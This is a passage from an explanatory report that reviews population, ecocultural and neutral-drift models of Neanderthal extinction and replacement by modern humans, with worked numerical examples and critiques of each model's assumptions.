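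Some of the model's settings also look out of date. Currat and Excoffier had modern humans spreading from 40,000 to 27,500 years ago, when the Neanderthals had probably already disappeared. To fit within current estimates of the overlap, the model would need more growth, more movement or a larger advantage.

The simulated modern humans also lived at 0.064 people per square kilometre, more than 60 times Schmidt and Zimmermann's estimate for the Aurignacian. If the simulated densities were too high by the same factor for both groups, lowering them would not change the speed in the wave formula. But each square would then hold so few people that chance would have much more influence on which groups survived.

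The later simulations of Tsoupas and colleagues make the same assumption of a higher modern human capacity.

Currat and Excoffier also tested a starting population of 14,000 modern human women along the southern edge of Neanderthal territory, instead of 40 in one square. This did not reduce the Neanderthals' genetic contribution, because people still met and competed one square at a time. In such a model, a large population far behind the front gives little help to the people at the front.

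In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), Axel Timmermann, a climate scientist at Pusan National University in South Korea, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. In the model, the two populations competed for the same food, and a small fraction interbred. He took the main parameters from climate simulations and from genetic and demographic data. To compare competition with other possible causes of the extinction, he switched abrupt climate change, competition and interbreeding on and off.

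In Timmermann's simulations, Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting food. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions but did not cause the extinction as a whole. His institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, announced that only competition could explain the rapid disappearance, and Timmermann called the event the first major extinction caused by our species.

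Timmermann chose how good modern humans were at finding food, so the simulation is not evidence that they were better at it. But without that advantage, Neanderthals in the model did not disappear as early as they actually did. This agrees with the wave formula, in which a small advantage produces a very slow front. The size of the advantage needed depends on the values used for growth and movement, as Currat and Excoffier's scenarios show.

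It is also unclear what the advantage was. The institute suggests better hunting, resistance to disease or higher fertility, and only better hunting is a difference in finding food. How much interbreeding contributed is less clear than the announcement implies, because Timmermann's conference abstract from the same year, *Simulating Neanderthal extinction*, gives it a larger role.

Timmermann's best argument against climate as the cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance, which doesn't need a simulation, is that they had already survived even more dramatic climate shifts than those at the time they disappeared.

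### Could Neanderthals have disappeared without a better competitor?

Neanderthals could also have interbred with modern humans until nobody was left whom an anatomist would recognise as a Neanderthal. Barton, Riel-Salvatore and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling Human Ecodynamics and Biocultural Interactions in the Late Pleistocene*, simulated this with agents representing individual people on a map of western Eurasia. In the main set-up, 100 Neanderthals lived in the west and 500 modern humans in the east. All agents had the same chances of reproducing and dying, and none competed for food. Each agent moved at random around a fixed home and could have children with anyone within reach. The team varied this reach from 2 to 32 map squares, or about 65 to 1,050 km in central Europe.

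Both populations stayed close to their starting numbers when the reach was short. When it was long, hybrids multiplied and the smaller population shrank, and it was more likely to disappear if the starting numbers were more unequal. These changes could happen quickly, within runs of only about nine average lifetimes.

The model gives modern humans no advantage in ability, so it shows that Neanderthals could disappear without one. But Barton and colleagues assumed the five-to-one majority and the long reach. They had some evidence for the reach from 167 collections of stone tools at 31 sites. The share of retouched tools fell over time, which they took as a sign that people moved camp less often and made longer trips from a base. This change began before modern humans were established in the region. However, longer hunting trips don't necessarily mean that people found partners further away,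 and the longest reach in the simulations is about the distance from Paris to Rome.

The genetics are harder to reconcile with the model. Each agent carries two copies of one gene, and anyone with one Neanderthal and one modern human copy counts as a hybrid. If 100 Neanderthals and 500 modern humans mix completely, 600 descendants should include about 17 Neanderthals, 167 hybrids and 417 modern humans. The number of Neanderthals has fallen by five-sixths, but one-sixth of all the gene copies are still Neanderthal, far more than the 2–3% in living people outside Africa. Mixing alone would produce that figure only if modern humans had outnumbered Neanderthals by more than 30 to one. Otherwise, natural selection or later migration must have removed most of the Neanderthal DNA. Barton and colleagues warn against taking even the relative number of hybrids in their model literally.

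They also say the model predicts that Neanderthals disappeared from east to west, and they compare this with the early modern human fossils in eastern Europe and the late Neanderthal fossils in Iberia. But they started the modern humans in the east and the Neanderthals in the west, so any mixing had to begin in the east. In ASU News' *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change*, Barton attributed the disappearance to Neanderthals being as behaviourally sophisticated as modern humans. The simulation is compatible with that view but can't support it, because the team set the two groups' fitness equal. Kolodny and Feldman's spatial model, covered in a later section, also gives neither group an advantage, but it relies on steady migration and chance.

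Other simulations focus on the land. Wegener (2021) explains in *Development and Application of a Climate-driven Human Dispersal Model* that researchers often use wave models to fill gaps where there are too few finds. Wegener also worked with Shao and colleagues at the University of Cologne on the 2024 Aurignacian study, which combined archaeological and climate data to estimate each place's *human existence potential*, or how well it suited people. In their model, this potential drives both population growth and movement.

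In the simulation, according to the German science news service idw, modern humans first expanded slowly from the Levant to the Balkans, then rapidly into western Europe. Their numbers then declined, before growing again in some regions as people advanced into new parts of Britain and Iberia. The change of pace could reflect better land, fewer Neanderthals or both. But the team used sites where modern humans settled to decide which places suited them. Their success in Europe is therefore part of the model's input, so we can't use the reconstruction to determine whether they had an advantage over the Neanderthals.

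The Cologne team's later study of Iberia, *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, includes both populations. People in its model move at random and multiply, as in the wave formula, but they also drift towards better land. They are less attracted to very thinly populated areas because people need one another's help. The team estimated the potential separately for each group, using 99 sites for Neanderthals and 66 early Aurignacian sites for modern humans.

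In the simulations, Neanderthals lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining when modern humans arrived. The study suggests that a severe cold period about 50,000 years ago, Heinrich Event 5, sped up the decline. Nautilus' *Did Humans or Climate Push the Neanderthals Over the Edge* reports that the model gave only a 1% chance of interbreeding, most likely in the north-west, where modern humans might have arrived before the last Neanderthals disappeared. If the two groups met so rarely, competition can't have done much to cause the Neanderthals' disappearance from Iberia.

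The early decline in the simulation depends on the assumed arrival date of modern humans and on the map of land suitable for Neanderthals. The team drew that map by matching sites of many different ages to the climate of about 40,000 years ago, though Neanderthals may already have abandoned some of those sites by then. Banks and colleagues, who also compared sites with climate, blamed competition instead.

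*Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* uses plant growth and game to estimate carrying capacity for Europe as a whole. This avoids a problem with maps based on sites, which can't easily distinguish land that people could not use from land that others kept them out of.

If the Neanderthals were already in decline, modern humans could have spread quickly with only a small advantage. Where Neanderthals had fallen to a tenth of the number the land could support, modern humans with a 2% higher carrying capacity would have advanced at 0.95 km per year. They would have advanced at the same speed against an undiminished Neanderthal population if their carrying capacity had been ten times higher than the Neanderthals'.

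## What if culture set how many people the land could support?

The models so far assume that each population has a fixed carrying capacity, but new skills can raise it. If larger populations are better at retaining skills, numbers and skill reinforce each other. Two populations with equal abilities could end up at very different sizes, and the larger could eliminate the smaller.

### How numbers and skill reinforce each other

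Suppose one adult in 25 knows how to make a fish trap, and each of these experts has a 30% chance of dying before teaching anyone. A population of 50 adults has two experts, so it has a 9% chance of losing the skill in each generation. A population of 125 has five experts, which lowers the chance to 0.2%. Over ten generations, the smaller population will probably lose the skill and the larger one will almost certainly keep it. The larger population also has more people who might invent something new.

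Suppose a district can support 200 people without a certain set of skills and 500 with it, and that it takes at least 260 people to keep the skills alive. A population of 200 stays at that size because it is too small to keep the skills that would let it grow, while a population of 500 is large enough to keep them and stays at 500. The same land can therefore support a stable population of either size, depending on the population's history.

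*Neanderthal Demographic Estimates* suggests that Neanderthals were in such a trap, in which small numbers alone limited their technical creativity. The study calls it a "Boserupian trap", after the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that population growth drives innovation. But its estimates of the total Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000, so it is hard to say how close the Neanderthals were to any threshold.

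The trap also depends on a sudden jump in carrying capacity. If capacity rose gradually with population size, for example as 100 plus half the population, every population in the district would settle at 200, whatever its history.

### How a small group could replace a larger one

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added culture to the Lotka-Volterra competition equations. Each population has two equations. For modern humans, they are:

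growth rate = r × (1 − (M + b × N) / K)

change in culture level = δ × M − γ × culture level

As before, M and N are the numbers of modern humans and Neanderthals, and b is the competition coefficient. The carrying capacity K is now a *step function* of the culture level, low below a threshold and high above it. Each person adds to the culture level at the rate δ, and it decays at the rate γ. In a population of constant size, gains and losses eventually balance, so we can describe a culture level by the number of people needed to sustain it.

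In the district above, 200 Neanderthals have a culture level of 200, which is below the threshold of 260. A band of 50 modern humans arrives from a population of 500, bringing that population's culture level of 500. Fifty people can't sustain that level for long, but while it stays above 260 the district can support 500 of them, so they multiply. If their number passes 260 before their culture level falls below it, they keep the higher capacity and the Neanderthals disappear. Otherwise their capacity falls to 200, and the two groups share the land.

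The table gives the smallest founding group that succeeds in this example, where populations grow by 30% per generation in empty land and the competition coefficients are 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gilpin and colleagues.

| Culture level on arrival | How fast it falls towards the level the group can sustain | Smallest successful group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6% of the gap per generation | About 12 |
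| 500 | 12% of the gap per generation | About 50 |
| 300 | 12% of the gap per generation | About 150 |
| Any | At once | 260 |

A small group can therefore replace a larger one if it arrives with a big enough cultural advantage and loses it slowly enough. This is why Gilpin and colleagues found that replacement was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed. Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* reports that the minimum modern human population needed for replacement fell as the initial cultural advantage increased or as cultural change slowed relative to population growth.

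The minimum also fell when Gilpin and colleagues let the competition coefficients depend on the difference in culture. A more skilled group might take more of the game or hold the best hunting grounds. For example, the difference in culture could raise the effect of each modern human on Neanderthals from 0.5 to 1 and lower the reverse effect from 0.5 to 0.25. A few skilled newcomers would then grow by 27% per generation instead of 24%, so they would have more time to pass the threshold. Once there were 500 of them, the remaining Neanderthals would decline at a rate of 45% per generation instead of 7.5%.

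Gilpin and colleagues describe the Neanderthal population in their model as "comparatively (although not absolutely) large". It can outnumber the incoming group, but it is too small to sustain the higher culture level itself. If 300 Neanderthals had lived in our district, they would have had the skills too, and their population would have grown to 500.

Gilpin and colleagues assumed that modern humans had a cultural advantage. They tried one version of the model in which the two groups had equal cognitive ability and another in which modern humans were better at learning. Marcus Feldman, a biologist at Stanford, concluded that modern humans' advantage did not necessarily come from a genetic change in the brain, according to Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*. The model supports that claim, but it can't show that the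 first modern humans in Europe were more skilled than the Neanderthals they met.

*Neandertals revised*, a review of the genetic and archaeological evidence, gives a reason to doubt that the first modern humans in Europe had a cultural advantage over the Neanderthals. It concludes that the cultural gap between the two populations was probably smaller than researchers had thought. It dates the major changes in the archaeological record, such as pictures of recognisable things, to only around 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans reached Europe. If the first arrivals had no such advantage, a small group could not have replaced the Neanderthals in the way that Gilpin and colleagues describe.

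### A sparse wave, then a dense one

A later version of the model doesn't require the first arrivals to be more skilled. Feldman and Gilpin planned to add movement across a landscape, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers add to Neanderthal debate* (2016). *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) adds this movement and tracks the number of skilled people in each place instead of a general culture level. In this model, modern humans can spread in two waves. The first is a sparse population with few skilled people, which lives alongside the Neanderthals. The second is much denser, and the Neanderthals may then disappear.

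*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) gives the clearest worked case, in which Neanderthals and modern humans have identical parameters. Both groups reproduce, move, learn and forget at the same rates, and each competition coefficient is 0.5. Each square kilometre can support 20 people of either group, or 50 if at least 13 of them have the necessary skills. Half of each population is skilled, so the higher capacity requires 26 people. The district described above has the same proportions.

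At first, 20 Neanderthals live on each square kilometre. The modern humans who arrive are too few to keep 13 skilled people in one place, so their capacity is also 20. But with a competition coefficient of only 0.5, they can still increase. The two groups stop growing when:

M + 0.5 × N = 20 and N + 0.5 × M = 20

Both M and N are then 20 / 1.5, or about 13. The first wave has reduced the Neanderthal population by a third, and neither group has the 26 people it needs to grow further.

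Behind the first wave, modern humans live at 50 per square kilometre. Some of them move into the zone where there are 13 of each group and push the modern human population at its edge above 26. The land's capacity for modern humans there then jumps to 50, the population grows to match, and the surplus moves on to the next stretch of land. Those 50 modern humans compete with the Neanderthals as much as 25 extra Neanderthals would, on land that supports only 20. With the growth rate that Kumata and colleagues use, the last Neanderthals decline by about 1.2% per year, so their number halves roughly every 60 years.

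In Currat and Excoffier's simulations, a large population far behind the front did little to help the people at the front. In this model, by contrast, the dense population behind the front drives the second wave, because without its migrants the land ahead would stay at 13 of each group. Numbers are therefore a cause of the replacement in a stronger sense than in the simple wave model.

Since the two groups have identical parameters, only their starting numbers decide which one survives on a given piece of land:

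| Neanderthals at the start | Modern humans at the start | Neanderthals at the end | Modern humans at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 33 | 33 |

In the model, Neanderthals would have replaced modern humans in the same way if they had started at the higher density, so it doesn't explain why modern humans reached that density first. Chance, richer land outside Europe or a difference in ability could each have been enough. If 70% of modern humans had learned the skills instead of 50%, they would have needed only 19 people per square kilometre to have 13 skilled ones. A population living alone at 20 per square kilometre would then have grown to 50 without outside help.

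Extinction also depends on the strength of competition. With these capacities, the second wave eliminates the Neanderthals only if the competition coefficient is above 0.4 (20 / 50). With a coefficient of 0.3, five or six Neanderthals would survive alongside 48 modern humans.

A population of 50 per square kilometre is tens of thousands of times denser than Schmidt and Zimmermann's estimate for the Aurignacian. Kumata and colleagues point out that only the ratio between the two capacities and the threshold matters, so the same results hold for 20 and 50 people per 10,000 square kilometres. That is true of their equations, but chance would matter much more at such low densities, as in Currat and Excoffier's simulations.

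### Does the timing fit?

For illustration, Kumata and colleagues assume that the population would double every 15 years in ideal conditions and that people spread with a diffusion coefficient of 10 square kilometres per year. The first wave then travels at 0.96 km per year and the second at about 0.20 km per year. At 1,000 km from the starting point, the two groups coexist for almost 3,900 years before the second wave arrives. At 4,000 km, they coexist for more than 15,000 years, which is longer than any estimate of the overlap in Europe.

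Faster movement would shorten the overlap. If children settled about 50 km from their parents' birthplaces instead of about 25 km, the diffusion coefficient would be 40 instead of 10, and both waves would travel twice as fast. The overlap at 4,000 km would still be about 7,700 years. If each wave kept a constant speed, the overlap should also lengthen steadily with distance. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues instead found a long overlap in the lower Danube basin and none in four other regions.

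The regions with no overlap are especially hard to explain. Wakano and colleagues note that the first wave's low density affects how visible it is to archaeologists. A sparse modern human population might well leave no known sites. But in the model, the Neanderthals disappear only when the dense second wave arrives, which should be easy to find. If the Neanderthals were gone before then, something else must have removed them.

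The model fits some other evidence better. It predicts small groups of early modern humans like those at Ranis, with the major cultural changes coming later. Wakano and colleagues also point out that long coexistence would have given the two populations time to interbreed.

### What a narrow corridor can stop

People often had to spread through narrow strips of habitable land between mountains, deserts and seas. Kumata and colleagues simulated this by joining two large areas with a corridor. The first wave always passed through, but the second slowed at the exit of a narrow corridor and, if the corridor was narrow enough, never left it.

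The reason is that people leaving a corridor spread sideways as well as forwards. This can thin the modern human population to fewer than 26 people per square kilometre, too few to keep the higher carrying capacity. The first wave needs no minimum density, so thinning doesn't stop it.

With the illustrative values, a corridor 44 km wide delayed the second wave by about 1,000 years, and one narrower than about 29 km stopped it completely. The length of the corridor made almost no difference. Slower waves are easier to stop, and Kumata and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this:

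widest corridor that stops the wave ≈ D / speed of the second wave

D is the diffusion coefficient. If 14 skilled people are needed instead of 13, the second wave slows to about 0.12 km per year, and the rule gives a width of 83 km, compared with about 80 km in the simulations. The rule is less accurate for faster waves. At 0.20 km per year, it gives 49 km, compared with 29 km in the simulations.

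Kumata and colleagues suggest two places where this may have happened, one of which is the Sinai Peninsula. A tradition of making *bladelets* (very small stone blades) spread from the Levant into Sinai but not into north-eastern Africa. The team treats bladelets as a sign of the dense, skilled population in the second wave. But the Isthmus of Suez is about 125 km wide, so with their example values it would stop the second wave only if desert had narrowed the habitable strip.

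The other is Iberia, where early Aurignacian sites are common along the northern coast and rare south of the Ebro basin. Mountains may have kept the second wave out. But *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* states that modern humans did not colonise southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago. The corridor model predicts that they arrived much earlier, in small numbers, because corridors do not stop the first wave. The review also describes a simpler explanation, that a cold period turned the south into a semi-desert with few plants and animals, leaving modern humans little reason to move there.

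The simulated barriers are also impassable, unlike real ones. Kumata and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how much a barrier slows the spread of culture.

### Do larger populations have more complex cultures?

All these models assume that population size affects how much skill a population can keep. *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity* (Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues, 2016) reviews the conflicting evidence. Most laboratory experiments and several influential models support the assumption. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd also found that larger populations on Pacific islands had more fishing and other food-getting tools, and that these tools were more complex. But many statistical studies of recent hunter-gatherers, including several by Mark Collard and colleagues, found that population size did not predict how complex their tools were. Temperature and plant growth, which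 indicate how risky it is to depend on the local food supply, were better predictors.

Fogarty and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right. The islands had similar environments, so the effects of population differences could show up. In harsh and unpredictable environments, the need to cope with risk may drive innovation instead. If so, the feedback between population size and skill should have been weaker in Ice Age Europe than on a Pacific island, which would count against the two-wave model. Three of the study's four researchers also worked on the ecocultural models, so they are not opponents of the idea.

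In their own simulations, the feedback is limited. Each simulated person either has or lacks each skill on a list of possible skills, and can invent new ones or learn them from others. With a list of 500, the number of skills in the population rose roughly in line with its size until it approached the limit. With a list of 50, it levelled off much sooner. More people therefore help most when the population is small and the list is long. Ice Age groups were small, but nobody knows whether Neanderthals and modern humans had equally long lists. A shorter list for Neanderthals would mean that the two groups differed in ability and could no longer be treated as identical.

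A steady rise in the number of skills is also not enough to create two stable population sizes. Some skill or combination of skills must raise the carrying capacity sharply once enough people have it. Kumata and colleagues assume that the carrying capacity more than doubles. None of the studies that link population size to tools tests whether such a sharp rise occurs.

### Why didn't the Neanderthals copy the skills?

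In *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority*, a Phys.org report on the 2016 model, Yirka (2016) wrote that it was unclear why Neanderthals would not have copied the newcomers' technology once its advantage was obvious. Wakano and colleagues and Kumata and colleagues assume that people learn only from their own group, so their models exclude such copying.

Copying might have failed because, in the models, the higher capacity requires a certain number of skilled people, so learning a technique isn't enough if too few people practise it. Before modern humans arrived, when there were 20 Neanderthals per square kilometre, 65% of them would have needed to be skilled instead of 50%. Once the first wave had reduced them to 13 per square kilometre, almost all of them would have needed the skills.

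But that calculation counts only Neanderthals as teachers. If the two groups had shared their knowledge freely, skilled people from both would have counted towards the total. During the second wave, Neanderthals would have had 25 skilled modern humans per square kilometre to learn from, well above the 13 required. The Neanderthal capacity would then also have risen to 50, and the two groups would have settled at 33 each. If both groups have identical parameters, the Neanderthals die out only if something stops them from learning from modern humans.

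Different languages, hostility or rare meetings could all have kept skills from passing between Neanderthals and modern humans, and a skill that takes years to learn is harder to get from strangers than a gene, which can pass in a single mating. But the interbreeding shows that some members of the two groups were in close contact, and some archaeologists think culture passed between them too. According to an abstract quoted by Discover, early modern humans in Europe took up personal ornaments from Neanderthals. The evidence given is that such ornaments were unknown among modern humans before they reached Europe but typical of the Châtelperronian. This argument depends on Neanderthals having made the Châtelperronian, which is disputed. If it is right, modern humans did learn from Neanderthals, and the models need an explanation for why the skills that mattered for survival did not pass between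 the groups as well.

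## Could steady migration and chance have replaced the Neanderthals without any advantage?

If two populations have the same growth rate and carrying capacity, and both competition coefficients are exactly 1, the Lotka-Volterra equations predict that their shares never change. But real populations are small enough for chance to change their shares. For example, a flood might drown one band, and a neighbouring band might take over its hunting grounds. *Neutral drift* is a change in each population's share through chance alone, when neither has an advantage. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether drift and a low rate of migration from Africa would have been enough to replace the Neanderthals.

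### Bands, deaths and copies

The model has two regions. Africa starts full of modern human bands, and Europe, which here includes the Levant, starts full of Neanderthal bands. Each region has a fixed number of territories with one band in each, and the two populations do not interbreed. The simulation then repeats these steps until one population is gone:

1. A randomly selected band dies out and leaves its territory vacant.
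2. Occasionally, a migrant band arrives from the other region.
3. A copy of another band in the region, or the migrant, fills the vacancy. Every candidate has the same chance.
4. A migrant that fails to get the territory disappears.

A band may die out because of bad weather, too few births or a fight with its neighbours. The model therefore allows for competition and even violence, as long as a band's species does not affect who wins.

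### Why one-way migration makes replacement certain

Suppose Europe has 100 territories and migrants come only from Africa. A migrant band has a 1 in 100 chance of filling a vacant territory. If it succeeds, it is one of 100 equal bands. Eventually all the bands in Europe will descend from just one of those 100, and the newcomer has a 1 in 100 chance of being that one, so only about one migrant band in 10,000 takes over Europe.

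The modern humans, however, need to succeed only once. If their last band in Europe dies out, another will arrive from Africa, but no band can replace the last Neanderthals. In the model, the Neanderthals will therefore die out eventually even without any disadvantage, however small the flow of migrants and whatever the size of the African population. Kolodny told the Associated Press that the model needed only "a tiny, tiny trickle of small bands" (Ritter 2017, *The Neanderthals' demise focus of research*).

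The number of band deaths before replacement rises with the square of the number of territories. With 200 territories instead of 100, only one migrant band in 40,000 succeeds.

### Why the odds rise with the square of the population ratio

If Neanderthals can also migrate to Africa, either population may win. Suppose Africa has ten times as many bands as Europe, and every band is equally likely to send out migrants. Africa then sends out ten times as many migrant bands as Europe. A band that settles in Europe is ten times as likely to take over the region as one that settles in Africa, because it has a tenth as many rivals. Multiplying these two factors gives modern humans odds of about 100 to 1.

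A migrant to Europe also faces fewer rivals for each vacancy, but vacancies are rarer there, so the two effects cancel. If all the bands had lived in one well-mixed population, the odds would have been only 10 to 1. In the simulations, the odds were close to the square of the population ratio, though slightly lower when Africa had far more bands than Europe.

Kolodny and Feldman tested the tenfold case with 500 bands in Africa and 50 in Europe. When they made each Neanderthal band ten times as likely as each African band to send out migrants, so that equal numbers travelled in both directions, the Neanderthals still won only about 10% of the time. The odds became even only when each Neanderthal band was 100 times as likely to do so.

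This tenfold ratio compares Africa with Europe and is unrelated to the tenfold estimate for south-western France. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that Africa had at least as many people as Europe, but they acknowledge that some readings of the archaeological record suggest small populations in much of Africa at the time.

### Is chance fast enough?

To compare the model with the archaeological record, Kolodny and Feldman counted how often each territory changed hands while both populations made up at least 10% of the bands in Europe. They rejected the neutral explanation if the real period of coexistence was as short as in the fastest 5% of their simulations.

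They assumed 12,000 years of coexistence. With 5,000 people in Europe, in bands of 50, they would reject the neutral explanation only if each territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. The fastest 5% of simulations therefore needed up to about 24 changes per territory. They compare this with replacement rates of 2–30% per generation among recent traditional societies, or one change every 83 to 1,250 years. The comparison is loose because those societies were mostly settled farmers in groups of hundreds or thousands.

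The 12,000-year period is longer than most estimates in this report. Bangor Daily News' *Humans didn't outsmart the Neanderthals. We just outlasted them* (2017) dates it to 51,000 to 39,000 years ago, which includes coexistence in the Levant. Kolodny and Feldman also ran the test with 5,000 years. The table extends their main result to shorter periods and more bands, using the roughly proportional relationship between the number of changes needed and the number of bands. Each figure is the longest average time between changes that would still pass the test.

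| Bands in Europe | 12,000 years of coexistence | 5,000 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 years | 210 years | 83 years |
| 500 | 100 years | 42 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 50 years | 21 years | 8 years |

With 100 bands, even 2,000 years is just within the range for traditional societies, but with 1,000 bands all three periods are outside it. Kolodny and Feldman also considered a population of 50,000, but they divided it into groups of 500, which again gives 100 groups. Bands of 50 would give 1,000. The neutral explanation therefore depends on Europe having had few independent groups. If Europe had only 1,500 people, as Schmidt and Zimmermann estimate for its western and central parts in the Aurignacian, chance could have replaced the Neanderthals much faster.

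Passing the test is also a low bar, because at the threshold only one simulation in 20 would be fast enough.

The test also leaves out the wait before a successful migrant band arrives. In the main simulations, a migrant band arrived once for every ten deaths. At that rate, 10,000 migrant bands would arrive over about 100,000 deaths, so each of 100 territories would change hands about 1,000 times. At one change every 500 years, that would take half a million years. More frequent migration would shorten the wait, but the model can't explain why the Neanderthals disappeared 40,000 years ago rather than much earlier or later.

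### Does the shape of Europe matter?

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, concluded that chance was far too slow to explain the replacement. Their model had a single row of bands, with 50 Neanderthal bands at one end and 50 modern human bands at the other. When a band died, a copy of one of its neighbours replaced it, so the two populations could gain or lose territory only at the border between them.

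With no advantage on either side, one population took over the whole row after an average of about 2,500 band lifetimes. For this to happen within 10,000 years, each band would have to last only four years, too short for a child to grow up. If bands lasted 20 years, replacement would take 50,000 years.

Kolodny and Feldman also tried a version of their model in which bands could replace only their neighbours, but they divided Europe into ten separate rows. With 100 bands, each row had only ten territories, and each territory changed hands a median of 28 times over 12,000 years, or once every 430 years.

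The difference comes mainly from the length of the rows. A border that moves back and forth at random takes about 100 times as long to cross a row ten times as long. Multiplying 28 by 100 gives 2,800, close to the 2,500 lifetimes that Shultz and colleagues found. Kolodny and Feldman say they chose ten rows somewhat arbitrarily. Real territories have neighbours on all sides, so neither arrangement represents Europe well.

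Arranging the bands in a single row also makes replacement slow when modern humans have an advantage. When Shultz and colleagues let modern humans win 55% of contests at the border, replacement took about 500 band lifetimes. For that to fit within 10,000 years, bands would have to last about 20 years each. If real bands lasted longer, replacement in a single row would take too long with a modest advantage as well as by chance alone.

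### How large must an advantage be to outweigh chance?

An advantage much smaller than 1 divided by the total number of bands has little effect on which population wins. In a well-mixed population of 100 bands, chance alone takes roughly 100 changes of occupant per territory to settle the outcome. If modern human bands are 0.1% more likely than Neanderthal bands to fill a vacancy, the ratio of modern human to Neanderthal bands grows by only about 10% in that time, so chance usually settles the outcome first. An advantage of 10% would more than double the ratio in eight changes.

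The next table shows the chance that one newly settled modern human band takes over all 100 territories, calculated with a standard formula for this kind of model.

| Modern human advantage in filling a vacancy | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|
| −10% | 0.0003% |
| −1% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

If migrants kept coming from Africa, a 1% disadvantage on their side would not save the Neanderthals. On average, about 170 bands would have to settle before one succeeded, compared with 100 if the migrants had no disadvantage. With a 10% disadvantage, it would take about 340,000 bands, so the Neanderthals would be safe for any realistic period.

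Kolodny and Feldman put the threshold at an advantage of about 0.01% for the whole population. They suggest it could have been 0.1% or even 1% where only hundreds or thousands of people interacted.

These values are well below the 5.8% per generation that modern humans needed to replace the Neanderthals in 5,000 years, starting from a minority of one to ten. An advantage large enough to meet that timetable would also have outweighed chance. If the advantage was below the threshold, the replacement had to rely on drift, which would have been fast enough only if there were few bands and territories changed hands often.

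### Full territories and equal bands

In the model, every territory is always occupied, and any vacancy fills immediately. But Fotiadou and colleagues found that late Neanderthals across Europe largely descended from a population that began to diversify in south-western France about 65,000 years ago, after the Neanderthals' range had contracted. Parts of Europe were therefore probably empty or nearly empty for long periods. In empty land, how fast a group multiplies and moves matters more than which neighbour happens to fill a vacancy. In the four regions where Neanderthal tools disappeared before modern human ones appeared, some territories may have had no occupants.

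Kolodny and Feldman acknowledge that Europe's carrying capacity probably changed a great deal during the replacement. This doesn't necessarily count against their model, since drift would act faster in a smaller Neanderthal population, but something else, such as climate, would then have to explain why the population shrank. The model also keeps the number of bands fixed, so it can't test whether a small population would die out by chance without any rival, as Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*.

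Treating the bands as interchangeable requires Neanderthals and modern humans to have the same carrying capacity and competition coefficients of exactly 1. With weaker competition between them, both could persist far longer than the model predicts.

Kolodny and Feldman think the differences between the two populations probably affected fitness, but that it is unclear which population had the overall advantage. They note that the two groups' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable shortly before the replacement. They also suggest that the burst of new tools and art in Europe could have resulted from the encounter between the two populations, rather than being the reason modern humans won. That would weaken the archaeological case for an advantage, but it isn't evidence that there was none.

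### Does the replacement look like chance?

The archaeological record seems to show modern humans advancing steadily as Neanderthals disappear, which looks more like an advantage than luck. Kolodny and Feldman reply that we see only a history in which modern humans won. If two people bet on fair coin tosses until one has all the money, the winner will usually have finished with a run of good luck. Similarly, in Kolodny and Feldman's simulations, the modern human share often rose almost continuously towards the end.

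In some simulations, modern humans had earlier reached a substantial share of the population and then declined. This would be very unlikely if they had a strong, constant advantage. Kolodny and Feldman cite modern human remains in the Levant from as early as 120,000 years ago, and DNA evidence of interbreeding about 100,000 years ago, as possible signs of such a rise and decline. But a changing climate could also have produced this pattern by favouring modern humans at one time and Neanderthals at another.

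In neutral simulations by Shultz and colleagues, Neanderthals often moved deep into modern human territory and stayed there for a long time, even when modern humans eventually replaced them. This almost never happened when modern humans had an advantage of 55% to 45%. Since archaeologists have found no Neanderthal remains in Africa, Shultz and colleagues consider an advantage more likely.

This is good evidence against a neutral border that moved freely between Europe and Africa. It is weaker evidence against Kolodny and Feldman's version with two separate regions, in which most migrant bands leave no lasting descendants. A few Neanderthal bands could have reached Africa and disappeared without leaving remains that anyone has found.

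Shultz and colleagues also note that modern humans replaced the Denisovans, a related population in Asia, and archaic populations in Africa. If each of the three replacements had been a coin toss, modern humans would have prevailed in all three only one time in eight. But their chances would have been much better than even each time if migrants kept coming from a larger modern human population.

Their most serious objection is to the assumption of one-way migration. They argue that if modern humans could settle in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals could not settle in theirs, modern humans already had an advantage, even if it isn't called one in the model. Kolodny and Feldman based the one-way flow on the absence of Neanderthal remains in Africa, but the record would look the same whether Neanderthals never migrated there or did so and failed to establish themselves.

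The two-way version partly avoids this objection, because it needs only a larger African population. That population could have been larger because Africa had more habitable land, even if modern humans were no better at using it. Katerina Harvati, a palaeoanthropologist at the University of Tübingen, told the Associated Press that the study did not address why modern humans left Africa. Kolodny called the evidence for repeated migration suggestive rather than conclusive, according to Ritter.

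Kolodny said in the Bangor Daily News that the model shows the Neanderthals would have disappeared even if modern humans had no advantage and climate had no effect, though it does not rule out either factor. That conclusion holds if migration was mostly one-way or came from a much larger population, and if territories changed hands often enough. A later section addresses whether a neutral model should be the default explanation.

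### Replacement by dilution

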